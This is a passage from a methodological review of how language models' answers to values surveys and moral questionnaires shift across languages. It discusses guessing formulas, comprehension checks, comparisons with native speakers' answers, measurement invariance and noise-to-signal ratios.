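where *v* is the mean of the answers given with understanding. With *v* at 8 and *g* at 40%, the mean is 7.0 if *d* is 5.5 and 6.0 if *d* is 3. This works only if the model treats a real question it can't read in the same way as an invented one.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the check questions are as difficult as the survey questions. A model may correctly interpret the Hausa words for "water" and "heat" but not the word for "justifiable". Checks that use children's science questions would then underestimate the share of survey answers that are guesses.

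### Failures of format

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the language. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) compiled reading comprehension scores for 14 African languages, including the four in Kazemi and colleagues' survey. They don't use a single cutoff for low-resource languages, but they found that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text.

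| Model | English | Average of 14 African languages | Guessing share by the formula, English | Guessing share by the formula, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 25.0% | 24.6% | 100% | 101% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.4% | 62.4% | 9% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.9% | 64.8% | 35% | 47% |

The formula implies that Llama 4 guesses on every English question, yet it solved 97.6% of the English maths problems in the same collection. It scored 11.2% on English knowledge questions, far below what guessing would give. Most likely, it gave its answers in a form that the scoring software did not recognise. The formula also implies that GPT-4.1 guesses on a third of English reading questions, which is probably wrong, since the much smaller Gemma 3 27B gets 93.4% of them right.

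The evaluation setup can change a model's score a lot. In a second evaluation that Azime and colleagues report, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 70.2% on reading comprehension in African languages and 92.6% in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe. The two evaluations cover different African languages, but that can't explain why the model scored only 63.0% in English in the first evaluation. A researcher should run the checks in English first, with the same instructions and scoring, because a failure there can't be due to the low-resource language.

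Azime and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o replied in the language of the prompt. It mostly did in Swahili but often didn't in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara. This is a weaker check, because a model can understand a question in Oromo and still answer in English.

### Right answers by luck

Some researchers keep only the questions a model gets right and assume it understood them. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) tested this assumption in *AfriSyCo*, a study of how easily models abandon a correct answer. They put 100 four-option knowledge questions in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba to seven small open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

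Of 4,041 readable first answers, 1,415 (35%) were correct. The formula gives a guessing share of 87%, so about 62% of the correct answers would have been lucky guesses. The team then asked those 1,415 questions again in new conversations, with the options in a different order. The models gave a readable, correct answer to 611 of them (43%).

The observed figure is close to what the formula predicts. If the models guessed afresh each time, about 54% of the answers should have been correct again. If they kept choosing the same position when they didn't know the answer, about 38% should have been. The observed figure lies between the two, although unreadable replies also lowered it. For weak models in these languages, one right answer is poor evidence of understanding, and Awuni and colleagues avoid calling it knowledge.

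### Checks built into moral questionnaires

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about things like harm, fairness and loyalty, includes two catch questions for excluding inattentive respondents. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) gave the questionnaire to XLM-R, one of the older masked models, and to single-language models. They tested Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese, none of which is low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff. They calculated a moral score for each sentence from the model's internal representation of it, and most scores fell between −1 (bad) and 1 (good).

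"Someone was good at math" is morally neutral and should score about 0. It did in English, Chinese and Czech, but XLM-R's score was moderately positive in Arabic, and both models' scores were moderately positive in German. The German translation contains *Leistungen*, which means achievements as well as performance, so the wording may have caused the German error.

The other catch question, "It is better to do good than to do bad", should score near the maximum, but its scores ran from −0.55 to slightly positive. None came close, even in English, so the failure was not limited to one language. Hämmerl and colleagues attribute such errors to a reliance on single words. XLM-R scored the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") at 0.65 and its English translation at −0.69, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English "gift". A researcher who didn't know what the German meant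 could mistake this difference of 1.34 for a moral one.

Two catch questions are too few to estimate the share of answers that are guesses. A model that guesses can also pass both. If 9 and 10 both count as passing on a ten-point scale, a model answering at random passes a given question 20% of the time and both questions 4% of the time.

### When guesses look like immature morals

In the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test of moral reasoning, respondents read a dilemma and rank the four most important of 12 considerations. The main score, from 0 to 100, rises with the weight they give to general principles, such as justice and rights. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, gave nine dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 in English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. They describe Hindi as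 medium-resource and Swahili as low-resource, though both are low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff.

| Model | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.7 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ChatGPT | 48.1 | 25.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | Not tested | 30.3 |

The team compared the scores with those of a model that picks four considerations at random, and concluded that ChatGPT did no better than chance in Hindi. They made the same claim about Llama 2, even though they had excluded Hindi for that model because the prompts were too long.

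The random baseline is useful because guessing lowers the score, and a low score looks like immature moral reasoning. If random choices scored 30, a model that understood half the questions, scored 55.7 on those and guessed on the rest would average about 43, close to GPT-4's Hindi score. GPT-4's drop from English to Hindi could therefore come from less principled reasoning or from guessing.

ChatGPT's published Hindi average of 25.6 also counts a missing result as zero. The model has no Hindi result for one of the nine dilemmas, and 25.6 is the sum of the other eight scores divided by nine. The average of those eight is 28.8, still far below the model's English score of 51.5 on the same dilemmas. Five of the eight Hindi scores are exact multiples of ten, which would be unusual for averages over 48 versions of the prompt and suggests that few versions produced a usable answer.

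Native speakers checked the translated dilemmas, and the team translated them back into English to see if the meaning had survived. These steps test the translation but not whether the model understood it. To check understanding, the Defining Issues Test includes a few irrelevant statements among the considerations, which reveal inattentive respondents. The team left these out of the analysis. If one of the 12 statements were irrelevant, a model choosing at random would rank it among its top four a third of the time. Comparing how often the model ranked irrelevant statements that highly in English and in Hindi would have helped to separate guessing from weaker moral reasoning.

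### Questions whose right answer is a value judgment

Some benchmarks score moral judgments as right or wrong. In *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, in English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian. They call Vietnamese low-resource, but all five languages are above the 0.1% cutoff. On short scenarios with two possible answers, the smaller Llama 3 model answered 88.3% correctly in English and 65.2% in Vietnamese, while GPT-4 answered 96.5% and 86.7% correctly.

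The paper reports that most differences between languages were not statistically significant, and interprets this as a sign that the models reason inconsistently. But a non-significant result doesn't show inconsistency. It means that the test did not detect a difference, either because there is none or because the data are too noisy to show it. The large accuracy gaps are better evidence of inconsistency than the tests.

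Measuring consistency also requires comparing answers to the same questions. If a model answers two-option questions with 80% accuracy in both English and Vietnamese, its answers match on every question if it makes the same mistakes in both languages, but on only 60% of them if its mistakes never overlap. The Mann-Whitney test that Zhou and colleagues used compares two sets of results as a whole, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

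The guessing formula is also hard to apply here. It would give GPT-4 a guessing share of 27% in Vietnamese, but some of the "wrong" answers may be different moral judgments. On long scenarios with three possible answers, Mixtral scored 27.6% in Vietnamese, below the 33% expected from guessing, so something other than guessing must have contributed.

The benchmark in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* tests whether more recent models can judge if an answer to a question expresses appropriate values. The questions and answers are in 14 languages, and native speakers provide the correct labels. With short instructions, GPT-5.2 was right 69.8% of the time, which the formula converts to a guessing share of 60% for two options. But it correctly judged 92% of the appropriate answers and only 58% of the inappropriate ones. Uniform guessing would affect both equally, so much of the error was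 leniency. When a detailed checklist replaced the short instructions, the model became too strict and correctly judged only 37% of the appropriate answers.

The checklist also changed how Urdu compared with the other languages. With short instructions, eight of the ten leading models scored higher in Urdu than their own average across languages. With the checklist, seven scored below it. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 79.5% to 74.6% in Urdu while rising from 75.1% to 83.9% in English. A lack of Urdu can't explain the good results with short instructions, although the longer checklist may have been harder to apply in Urdu. The labels are not fully independent of the models, because five models, including GPT-5.2, flagged answers for the native speakers to review again.

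A comprehension check should therefore have an answer that does not depend on values. Most Malaysian respondents to the World Values Survey would fail a check that required them to agree with the seemingly obvious statement "Violence against other people is never justifiable."

### Understanding the text but scoring it higher

A model can also understand a text well but use the rating scale differently in another language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) studied eight models that rate the quality of other models' responses. The researchers used the same questions and responses in English and 22 professional translations, and measured each language's resources by its share of Common Crawl.

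On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic scored near the top, while English, French, Spanish and Italian scored near the bottom. Hindi is low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff, but Arabic is not. Among the four models trained specifically to score responses, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern.

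Guessing can't be the main cause, because the models usually picked the better of two responses, often more than 90% of the time. A model that scored half the responses at random could not do that. Skywork-LLaMA-8B, for example, ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with the same passing score for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A comprehension check based only on ranking pairs would miss this difference.

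The team found that models tended to give higher scores to text they were less certain about. Uncertainty explains only part of the pattern, because language still predicted the score after the team accounted for it.

These models rated responses rather than answering a survey, so the result may not apply to surveys. If it did, a model would look more permissive in Hindi on every item where 10 means "always justifiable". Guessing pulls averages towards the middle of the scale, while a general tendency to give higher numbers raises them all. Factual questions on the same scale could detect this tendency, for instance if the model also rated both elephants and mice as larger in Hindi than in English.

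### Words without an equivalent

A model may fail a comprehension check because of the translation rather than a misunderstanding. Suppose a language has no exact word for "justifiable" and its questionnaire uses one closer to "forgivable". A model that rates divorce higher in that language may have understood the word correctly. If a researcher asks it to restate the item in English and it writes "forgivable", a check against the English original will count that correct reading as an error.

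Even school science questions raise this problem. Bayes and colleagues report that translators could choose different expressions for terms that had no direct equivalent in the target language. They also could not translate every question into every language, so the Hausa and Zulu science scores come from partly different sets of questions.

The objection is strong against checks that take English as the standard, but much weaker against factual questions such as the one about the elephant. A researcher can avoid most of it by taking the right answers from speakers of the language. The speakers and the model could both judge whether the disputed word fits everyday situations, such as a parent stealing bread for a hungry child. If the model agrees with the speakers, it has probably understood the word. The language shift then reflects a real difference between concepts, but doesn't show that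 the model's values changed, because the two questionnaires asked about different things.

### The bias from dropping failed items

Dropping items when a model fails the check can distort the remaining results. Models are probably more likely to fail on abstract or culturally specific items, and those may also be the ones where values really differ between languages.

Suppose a survey has 20 items. A model's views differ by two points between English and Amharic on ten of them and don't differ on the other ten, so the average gap is 1.0. If the model fails the checks for eight of the first ten items and two of the others, dropping those failed items lowers the average gap to 0.4 and hides more than half of the difference.

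Dropping items doesn't remove all the guesses either. If a model guesses on 40% of four-option checks and answers the rest correctly, it passes 70% of them, and about one in seven of those passes is luck. Asking each check again with the options in a new order would remove most of the lucky passes.

A fairer analysis reports the gap with and without the failed items. If the model fails an item in Amharic, the researcher should drop it from the English results too, so that both averages cover the same questions. When the gap changes a lot, the researcher should look at which items failed. If most of them are about religion or family, the remaining items can't support a claim about those topics.

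## Comparing the shift with what speakers of the language answer

Suppose a model's Hausa answers differ from its English ones, the difference persists through repetition, rewording and a second translation, and the model passes the comprehension checks. Its Hausa answers may still be unrelated to what Hausa speakers think. Comparing them with speakers' own answers adds evidence, because there is no particular reason to expect a misreading or an answering habit to reproduce the differences between human populations. Luck could explain a match on one item, but it is a poor explanation for matches on dozens of items.

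The comparison consists of three tests:

- Direction: do the model's answers move closer to the speakers' answers when the prompt switches to their language?
- Structure: do answers to different items go together as they do in people? If people who accept divorce also tend to accept abortion, the model's answers should show the same link.
- Specificity: are the model's answers closer to those of these speakers than to those of other populations?

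### How guessing can bring a model closer to people

The direction test is the easiest to pass by accident, because guessing pulls averages towards the middle of the scale, and the speakers' average may lie in that direction. The table uses invented averages on a scale from 1 to 10 for a model that guesses on 40% of draws in the second language.

| Item | Model in English | Speakers | Model with 40% guesses | Distance from speakers |
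|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Falls from 4.0 to 3.0 |
| Cheating on taxes | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | Falls from 1.0 to 0.4 |
| Importance of God | 7.0 | 9.5 | 6.4 | Rises from 2.5 to 3.1 |
| Violence | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.4 | Rises from 0.7 to 2.1 |

A researcher who asked only about divorce and taxes would conclude that the model had adapted to the speakers. The last two items are more informative because the speakers' averages are more extreme than the model's English answers, so guessing moves the model's answers away from the speakers' averages. Researchers should report such items separately.

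Guessing can pass the specificity test too, since it can make a model look more Malaysian than German on the item about violence.

The structure test has a better chance of detecting the problem. If a model guesses on 40% of its answers, independently for each item, only 36% of its answers to a pair of items will contain no guess. A correlation of 0.50 between two items would then fall to 0.18 or less, provided the guesses vary at least as much as the answers they replace.

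### Two models answering in Czech

Libovický put 143 items to small versions of Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5 in English, German and Czech, none of which is low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff. He compared the models' answers with those of people in six countries (the abstract mentions five). He rescaled all answers to a 0–1 scale and averaged the squared difference between the model's answers and the human average across items. By this measure, the distance between two human populations ranges from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

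How he obtained the answers often mattered more than these differences between countries. When Mistral reasoned in English before answering, its distance from Americans was 0.022 with ordinary sampling but 0.188 when the software always chose the most probable word. Reasoning before answering brought Mistral and Llama closer to Americans when combined with sampling, but moved EuroLLM further away, from 0.059 to 0.125. Some of the benefit of sampling may again come from the pull towards the middle, since an average over many sampled answers is usually less extreme than a single most probable answer.

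The next table gives the distances for Llama and Mistral with reasoning and sampling.

| People in | Llama, English | Llama, Czech | Mistral, English | Mistral, Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| United States | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.039 |
| Britain | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Germany | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.056 |
| Iran | 0.118 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
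| China | 0.111 | 0.087 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

Llama passes the direction test because switching to Czech moved its answers closer to those of Czechs. But the switch also moved them closer to everyone else's, and most of all to those of Iranians and Chinese people. In both languages, Llama's answers were closest to those of the British, and Czechs ranked fourth. A general move towards moderate answers would produce the same pattern, which has nothing specifically Czech about it.

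Mistral shows the reverse. Its answers were closest to those of Americans in English and those of Czechs in Czech, which looks like a pass on specificity, but its Czech answers were further from those of Czechs than its English answers were. Its Czech answers were also only 0.003 closer to those of Czechs than to those of Americans, and Libovický found that estimates from about 100 samples can still be off by 0.005. Across all his models and setups, matching the prompt language to the country was only weakly related to how close the answers were to those of people there.

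### Self-correlation distance

To test structure, Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of items, across respondents for people and across conversations for a model. The self-correlation distance measures how much the two sets of correlations differ. Up to a scaling factor, it is

distance = √ Σ (r_model − r_human)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of items. Suppose that in people, accepting divorce has a correlation of 0.6 with accepting abortion and −0.4 with the importance of God. If a model's correlations are 0.9 and −0.8, the differences are 0.3 and 0.4, and the distance over these two pairs is 0.5. The model has linked the right items but linked them too tightly.

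The self-correlation distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. In English, the models' distances from Americans ranged from 1.17 to 2.13. Mistral with reasoning and sampling matched the American averages best, but its distance was 1.62. Llama with the same setup matched the averages less well but had a smaller distance, 1.29. So a model can reproduce a country's average answers without reproducing how its people combine their opinions.

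Libovický interprets the strong correlations as overly rigid patterns that miss the inconsistency of human values. The overall strength of the correlations was 2.80 for Mistral and 1.66 for Americans. There are other possible reasons for such a gap:

- The models answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so they could see their earlier answers and stay consistent with them.
- Chance correlations are larger in small samples. Between two unrelated items, they are typically about 0.10 with 100 conversations but only 0.02 with the 2,596 American respondents.
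- People's answers contain noise, which weakens the correlations between items. If the reliability of every item were 0.6, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.30.

A short distance can also mislead. If a model's answers are unrelated to each other, its correlations are all near zero, and it will look most like the population with the weakest correlations. Correlations were weaker in Iran, Germany and China than in the United States. Llama had the weakest correlations of any model when it answered in English without reasoning, and its distance was 0.93 from China, 0.95 from Germany and 1.26 from the United States. A researcher should check that a model's correlations are strong enough to compare before concluding that it resembles a particular country.

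Reversed statements provide a simpler test of structure. *GYROval* describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Scores on items worded in opposite directions correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people but at +0.61 to +0.81 in models, meaning that models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite.

### Crossing the prompt language with a stated country

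The language of a question may affect a model's answer directly, or the model may use it to infer where the user lives. To separate these effects, Jeripity Venkata (2026) used a design similar to Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, but with ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage and whether to leave ageing parents for a job abroad. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash four versions of each dilemma, in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India".

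Two other models rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The language effect is the rating with the local language minus the rating with English, with the country stated in both cases.

| Model | Effect of the local language | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.144 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.139 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.094 | 0.097 |

The local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. Both models received the same translations, and the same two models rated their replies, so a fault that affected both equally can't explain the opposite shifts. These shifts also make it hard to argue that the language simply brings out its speakers' culture, since we would then expect both models to move the same way.

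The effects are small and uncertain. Correcting for three tests raises the p-values for Claude and Gemini to about 0.05 and 0.10. Each prompt ran only once, at temperature 0, the translations came from Google Translate, and the correlation between the two raters was only 0.575. The raters may also score the same advice differently in Hindi and English, and that difference could vary with a model's style.

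The languages besides English were Hindi, Mandarin, Russian, Portuguese, Spanish, Korean, German and Japanese, of which only Hindi is low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff. Nigeria was among the ten countries, but its prompts were all in English. Hausa prompts would have added a language with far less text than Hindi.

Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with World Values Survey data and concluded that it was 0.76 points too individualist on average. This figure depends on doubtful human benchmarks. On the 1-to-5 scale, the benchmark for attitudes to authority is exactly 1.00 in China and 5.00 in Mexico. He explains such values as averages at the end of the survey's scale, but that would require every respondent in a country to choose the same extreme answer. He also matched each dilemma to a single survey item, using attitudes to divorce for arranged marriage. The comparison between languages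 in the table does not use these benchmarks.

This design does not yet include a mismatch between language and country. A researcher could write "I am from Germany" in Hindi. If the model's answers stayed close to those of Indians, the language would be affecting them independently of the stated country.

### Speakers' moral values and a model's decisions

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 open models, tested in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, with people who judged moral dilemmas in their own languages. One of its datasets, UniMoral, contains dilemmas that people judged separately in each language, so translation cannot explain the results on that dataset. UniMoral also includes these people's answers to a questionnaire about moral values.

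Agreement with the speakers' majority decisions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Hindi is the only one of the six that is low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff. If two possible decisions were about equally common, guessing would score about 0.5. The Hindi score is below that, which could be due to a consistent bias, unusable answers or a difference in values.

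Farid and colleagues then tested whether the speakers' values predicted the models' decisions. Concern about care and harm did not predict them in any language, and none of the five values did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Concern about fairness was negatively linked to the decisions in English and positively linked in Spanish. In Russian, the link was negative for authority and positive for sanctity. Four of the 30 links tested were therefore significant, where chance alone would produce one or two.

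These results don't support the idea that models adopt a community's values when they switch to its language, but they aren't strong evidence against it either. The models had no obvious way of knowing the values of the particular people who had judged the same dilemmas. The test also needs a human baseline, because if speakers' values barely predict their own decisions, we shouldn't expect those values to predict a model's.

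Explanations that seem to fit a culture need the same caution. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning appealed mostly to consequences in five languages and mostly to duty in Hindi. Farid and colleagues note that this fits earlier work on South Asian moral norms, but their own human data don't confirm it because of the missing links in Hindi.

### Sri Lankan values in Sinhala

Comparisons with speakers' own answers are rare for languages with less text than Hindi. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 Sri Lankans in Sinhala, Tamil and English and kept the 40 values that more than half endorsed. They tested models in Sinhala and English, but not in Tamil. They describe Sinhala as low-resource without giving a cutoff.

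The 1,000 test questions each contain two statements, and the model decides whether one, both or neither is justifiable. Command-R answered 71.1% correctly in English and 28.6% in Sinhala, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.4% and 63.9%. Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, scored 95.1% in English and 95.5% in Sinhala, so a large gap between English and a low-resource language like Sinhala is not inevitable.

However, the scores can't show whether a model moves towards Sinhala speakers. The correct answer is the same in both languages, so a model that expressed different values in Sinhala would lose points. The test also can't show whether a model matches Sinhala speakers in particular, since many of the 40 values, such as health and generosity, are common around the world. Telling models to judge from a Sri Lankan perspective made little difference to the results.

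The survey's sample is also weak. The respondents were online volunteers, and even a random sample of 205 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points at the team's 85% confidence level. Values close to the 50% threshold could easily have fallen on the other side. The team used the survey to choose topics, but took the correct answers from adapted exam questions and from scenarios that Sri Lankan students had checked. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with those answers, not with the range of opinions among Sinhala speakers.

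### Whose average the model should match

A country's average can differ from the average among speakers of one of its languages. Suppose Hausa speakers make up 30% of a country and average 2 on the divorce item, while everyone else averages 5. The national average is 4.1. If a model answers 3 in English and 4 in Hausa, the switch to Hausa moves its answer towards the national average and away from the Hausa speakers' average. Researchers should compare the model's answers with those of people who took the survey in Hausa, if there are enough of them.

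Averages also hide differences within a population. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, using only English prompts. Country explained about as much of the variation in how well the models matched individual respondents as 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Country and social characteristics together predicted the match clearly better than either alone. A model may therefore match a country's educated city dwellers but not most of its people, especially if the text available in the language comes mainly from that group.

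The studies in this section don't report test-retest figures for people on values items, so we can't tell from them how closely a model's answers should agree with people's if the match were perfect. The figure of 0.78 in the Lithuanian audit came from a survey about work. Noise in individual answers hardly affects an average over 1,200 people, so the missing figures matter mainly for the structure test.

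A model's answers can also match people's because it memorized the survey. Wightman and colleagues warn that current models were probably trained on the World Values Survey's questions and published results. Reproducing a published average would show knowledge of a country rather than a change in the model's own answers.

A faulty translation can also produce a match. If people and models both agree more readily with the mistranslated Vietnamese item about working mothers, the model's answers shift towards those of Vietnamese speakers when it answers in Vietnamese. The model then passes the direction test because it and the speakers answered the same mistranslated item.

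### When averages are comparable

Survey researchers use measurement invariance to decide whether they can compare answers between populations. A common model of a survey answer is

answer = τ + λ × attitude + error

Here λ is how strongly the answer changes with the attitude, and τ is the answer expected from someone whose attitude score is zero. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each of which includes the ones before it.

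| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which attitude | Whether the same concept exists in each group | The divorce item reflects respect for the law in one language and personal freedom in another |
| Metric | λ | How the attitude relates to other things, such as education | The same change in attitude moves the answer by one point in one language and half a point in another |
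| Scalar | τ | Averages | A harsher word for "justifiable" lowers everyone's answer by one point |

A language shift is a difference between averages, so interpreting it as a difference in values requires scalar invariance, which human surveys often lack. A well-known example is Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines World Values Survey items on autonomy, choice, equality and political voice. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that its scale was not invariant across countries or ten cultural zones. According to *GYROval*, only the part on personal choice, which covers divorce, abortion and homosexuality, was comparable across countries in his analysis.

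Welzel rejects strict invariance as a requirement. In *Non-invariance?* (2021), he and his colleagues argue that it often fails because of arithmetic rather than differences in how people understand the questions. When a group's average is close to the end of a closed scale, its answers have little room to vary. On a scale from 1 to 10 with an average of *m*, the variance can't exceed (10 − *m*)(*m* − 1). For the violence item, which averages about 1.3 in Germany and 3.3 in Malaysia, the limits are about 2.6 and 15.4. The item's relationship to an underlying attitude can therefore look weaker in Germany even if people in both countries understand the question the same way. Welzel and colleagues defended this argument with a mathematical proof in *Against the Mainstream*.

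They also treat a values index as formative, meaning that its items together define the concept, much as income and education might define social status. On this view, the items don't need to correlate in the same way everywhere, and an index is judged by how well it predicts other things, such as how democratic a country is. *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) had already proposed such external links as the main test of validity.

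Meuleman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that external links can't replace the invariance tests, because comparing those links between countries already assumes that the measurements are comparable. They also find too little theoretical support for treating values as formative. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, adds that averaging the items assumes that they contain no measurement error and all contribute equally. He still considers a measure of liberal ideas about democracy reasonably comparable across most countries, although it lacks scalar invariance.

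Welzel's argument shows that a failed invariance test doesn't prove that people misunderstood the questions. Their averages may still not be comparable, and the errors in the Hausa and Vietnamese questionnaires give good reason to doubt the comparison on particular items. The same arithmetic applies to models. If a model's average moves from 9 in English to 6 in Hausa, the correlations between its answers may change simply because the answers have more room to vary.

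Some comparisons depend less on invariance than others. When a model and a group of people answer the same Hausa questionnaire, the wording is the same, so the comparison mainly requires that the model interpret it as people do. The direction test adds the model's answers to an English questionnaire, and the specificity test adds answers from people who used other translations. Differences between the questionnaires are therefore more likely to affect these two tests.

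### A stable shift that matches nobody

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a language shift that is stable, survives every change of wording and passes the comprehension checks, but matches no human population. One view is that the shift is a real property of the model, and *GYROval* accordingly treats cultural value orientation as measurable in a model without a human baseline. A person whose opinions match no national average still has opinions, and a model whose answers about divorce are consistently stricter in Hausa affects its Hausa-speaking users whether or not other people would answer the same way. Farid and colleagues also caution against treating a community's measured values as the single correct position, so a mismatch is not automatically an error.

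The opposing view is that such a shift isn't a cultural value. A culture belongs to a group of people, so the shift can't be identified as cultural without a group to compare it with. It could also be an undiscovered artefact, however many checks the model has passed. And values should influence behaviour, but *GYROval* mentions work by Kovač and colleagues in which the values models expressed had correlations below 0.3 with their choices in a donation task.

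Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers state which claim they are making. Researchers who claim that a model has taken on the values of Hausa speakers need to show that its answers in Hausa match theirs. They don't need that match to claim that the model has a stable tendency to be stricter in Hausa, but the tendency should also appear outside the questionnaire. For example, a model that rates divorce as less justifiable in Hausa should also be more cautious about recommending divorce when it advises someone in an unhappy marriage in Hausa. If its advice is the same in both languages, the shift only shows how the model fills in questionnaires, and there is little reason to call it a value.

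## Combining the controls in one analysis

Each control produces its own figure, such as the spread of repeated answers or the share of failed comprehension checks, and no single figure is enough to explain why answers differ between languages. A one-point gap between two languages can be large compared with sampling noise but smaller than the effect of rewording the question. Even if the gap exceeds both, it can be exactly what guessing would produce.

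### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad combined sampling noise and wording sensitivity in one number. They put ten items, including abortion, the importance of God and trust in other people, to 12 models ranging from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To measure sampling noise, they sent one fixed prompt ten times with different seeds. To measure wording sensitivity, they wrote 30 introductions, with ten descriptions of the respondent (such as "a typical person") in each of three tones. The question itself stayed the same. For each model and item,

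noise-to-signal ratio = (seed deviation + prompt deviation) / spread between models

The two deviations are the standard deviations of the answers, one over the ten seeds and the other over the 30 introductions. The spread is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the item. For Phi3-Mini on homosexuality, the ratio is (1.40 + 1.51) / 2.16, or 1.35, so the noise in its answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

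The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-item pairs (42%) and exceeded 2 for 14 of them. Three further pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The highest ratio was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B, a model with extra training in Arabic, on the abortion item. The ratio exceeded 1 on nine of the ten items for Yi-6B and on none for Qwen2.5-3B. It exceeded 1 on six items for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so larger models aren't necessarily steadier. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend against basing claims about culture on items with a ratio above 1, which would exclude four of the ten items for the median model.

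Which pairs exceed the threshold depends on how the deviations are combined. Independent deviations combine as the root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller than their plain sum. For Phi3-Mini this gives 2.06 instead of 2.91, and the ratio drops to 0.95. Judging by the published deviations, about a quarter of the 49 pairs would also drop below 1. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the plain sum as a deliberately cautious upper bound. They also ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at the default temperature throughout, so for these models the prompt deviation already includes sampling noise and the sum counts it twice.

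In another respect the ratio is too low, because the 30 introductions didn't change the wording of the item itself. When the team earlier asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the median ratio for that item was 1.45 rather than 0.95.

All the prompts were in English, even for the models built for Chinese and Arabic, and the signal in the ratio is the difference between models. The 42% therefore describes how well an English questionnaire distinguishes models. It doesn't show how often noise would hide a difference between the same model's answers in English and Hausa.

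### From models to languages

To adapt the ratio, a researcher would keep the model fixed and replace the spread between models with the gap between that model's average answers in two languages. They would need to estimate the noise separately in each language, because averaging the two estimates would hide the problem if the model's answers were much less consistent in one language.

The model that guesses on 40% of draws in its second language rates divorce at 7.0 on average in that language and 8.0 in English. Suppose its averages under different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.5 in English and 1.2 in the second language. Its repeated answers to one wording have a standard deviation of 0.6 in English and 2.24 in the second language. Adding the two standard deviations for each language and dividing by the one-point gap gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.1 in English and 3.4 in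 the second language.

The item fails the threshold of 1 in both languages. But the deviations describe single answers, and the researcher wants to compare averages, which vary much less. Nguyen and Ahmad likewise describe a ratio of 1 as the limit for a single administration of the survey. A high ratio means that one answer per language is nearly useless, but a few hundred answers under varied wordings may still measure the gap well.

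The adapted ratio is also misleading when there is no gap. If a model answers almost exactly 8 in both languages, the signal is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large, even though the researcher has measured the absence of a shift precisely. The ratio also misses consistent errors, since it is zero for a model that reads the scale backwards on every draw and under every wording. For comparing languages, it is better to report the gap with its standard error and use the ratio only to find items that need more data.

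### A crossed variance model

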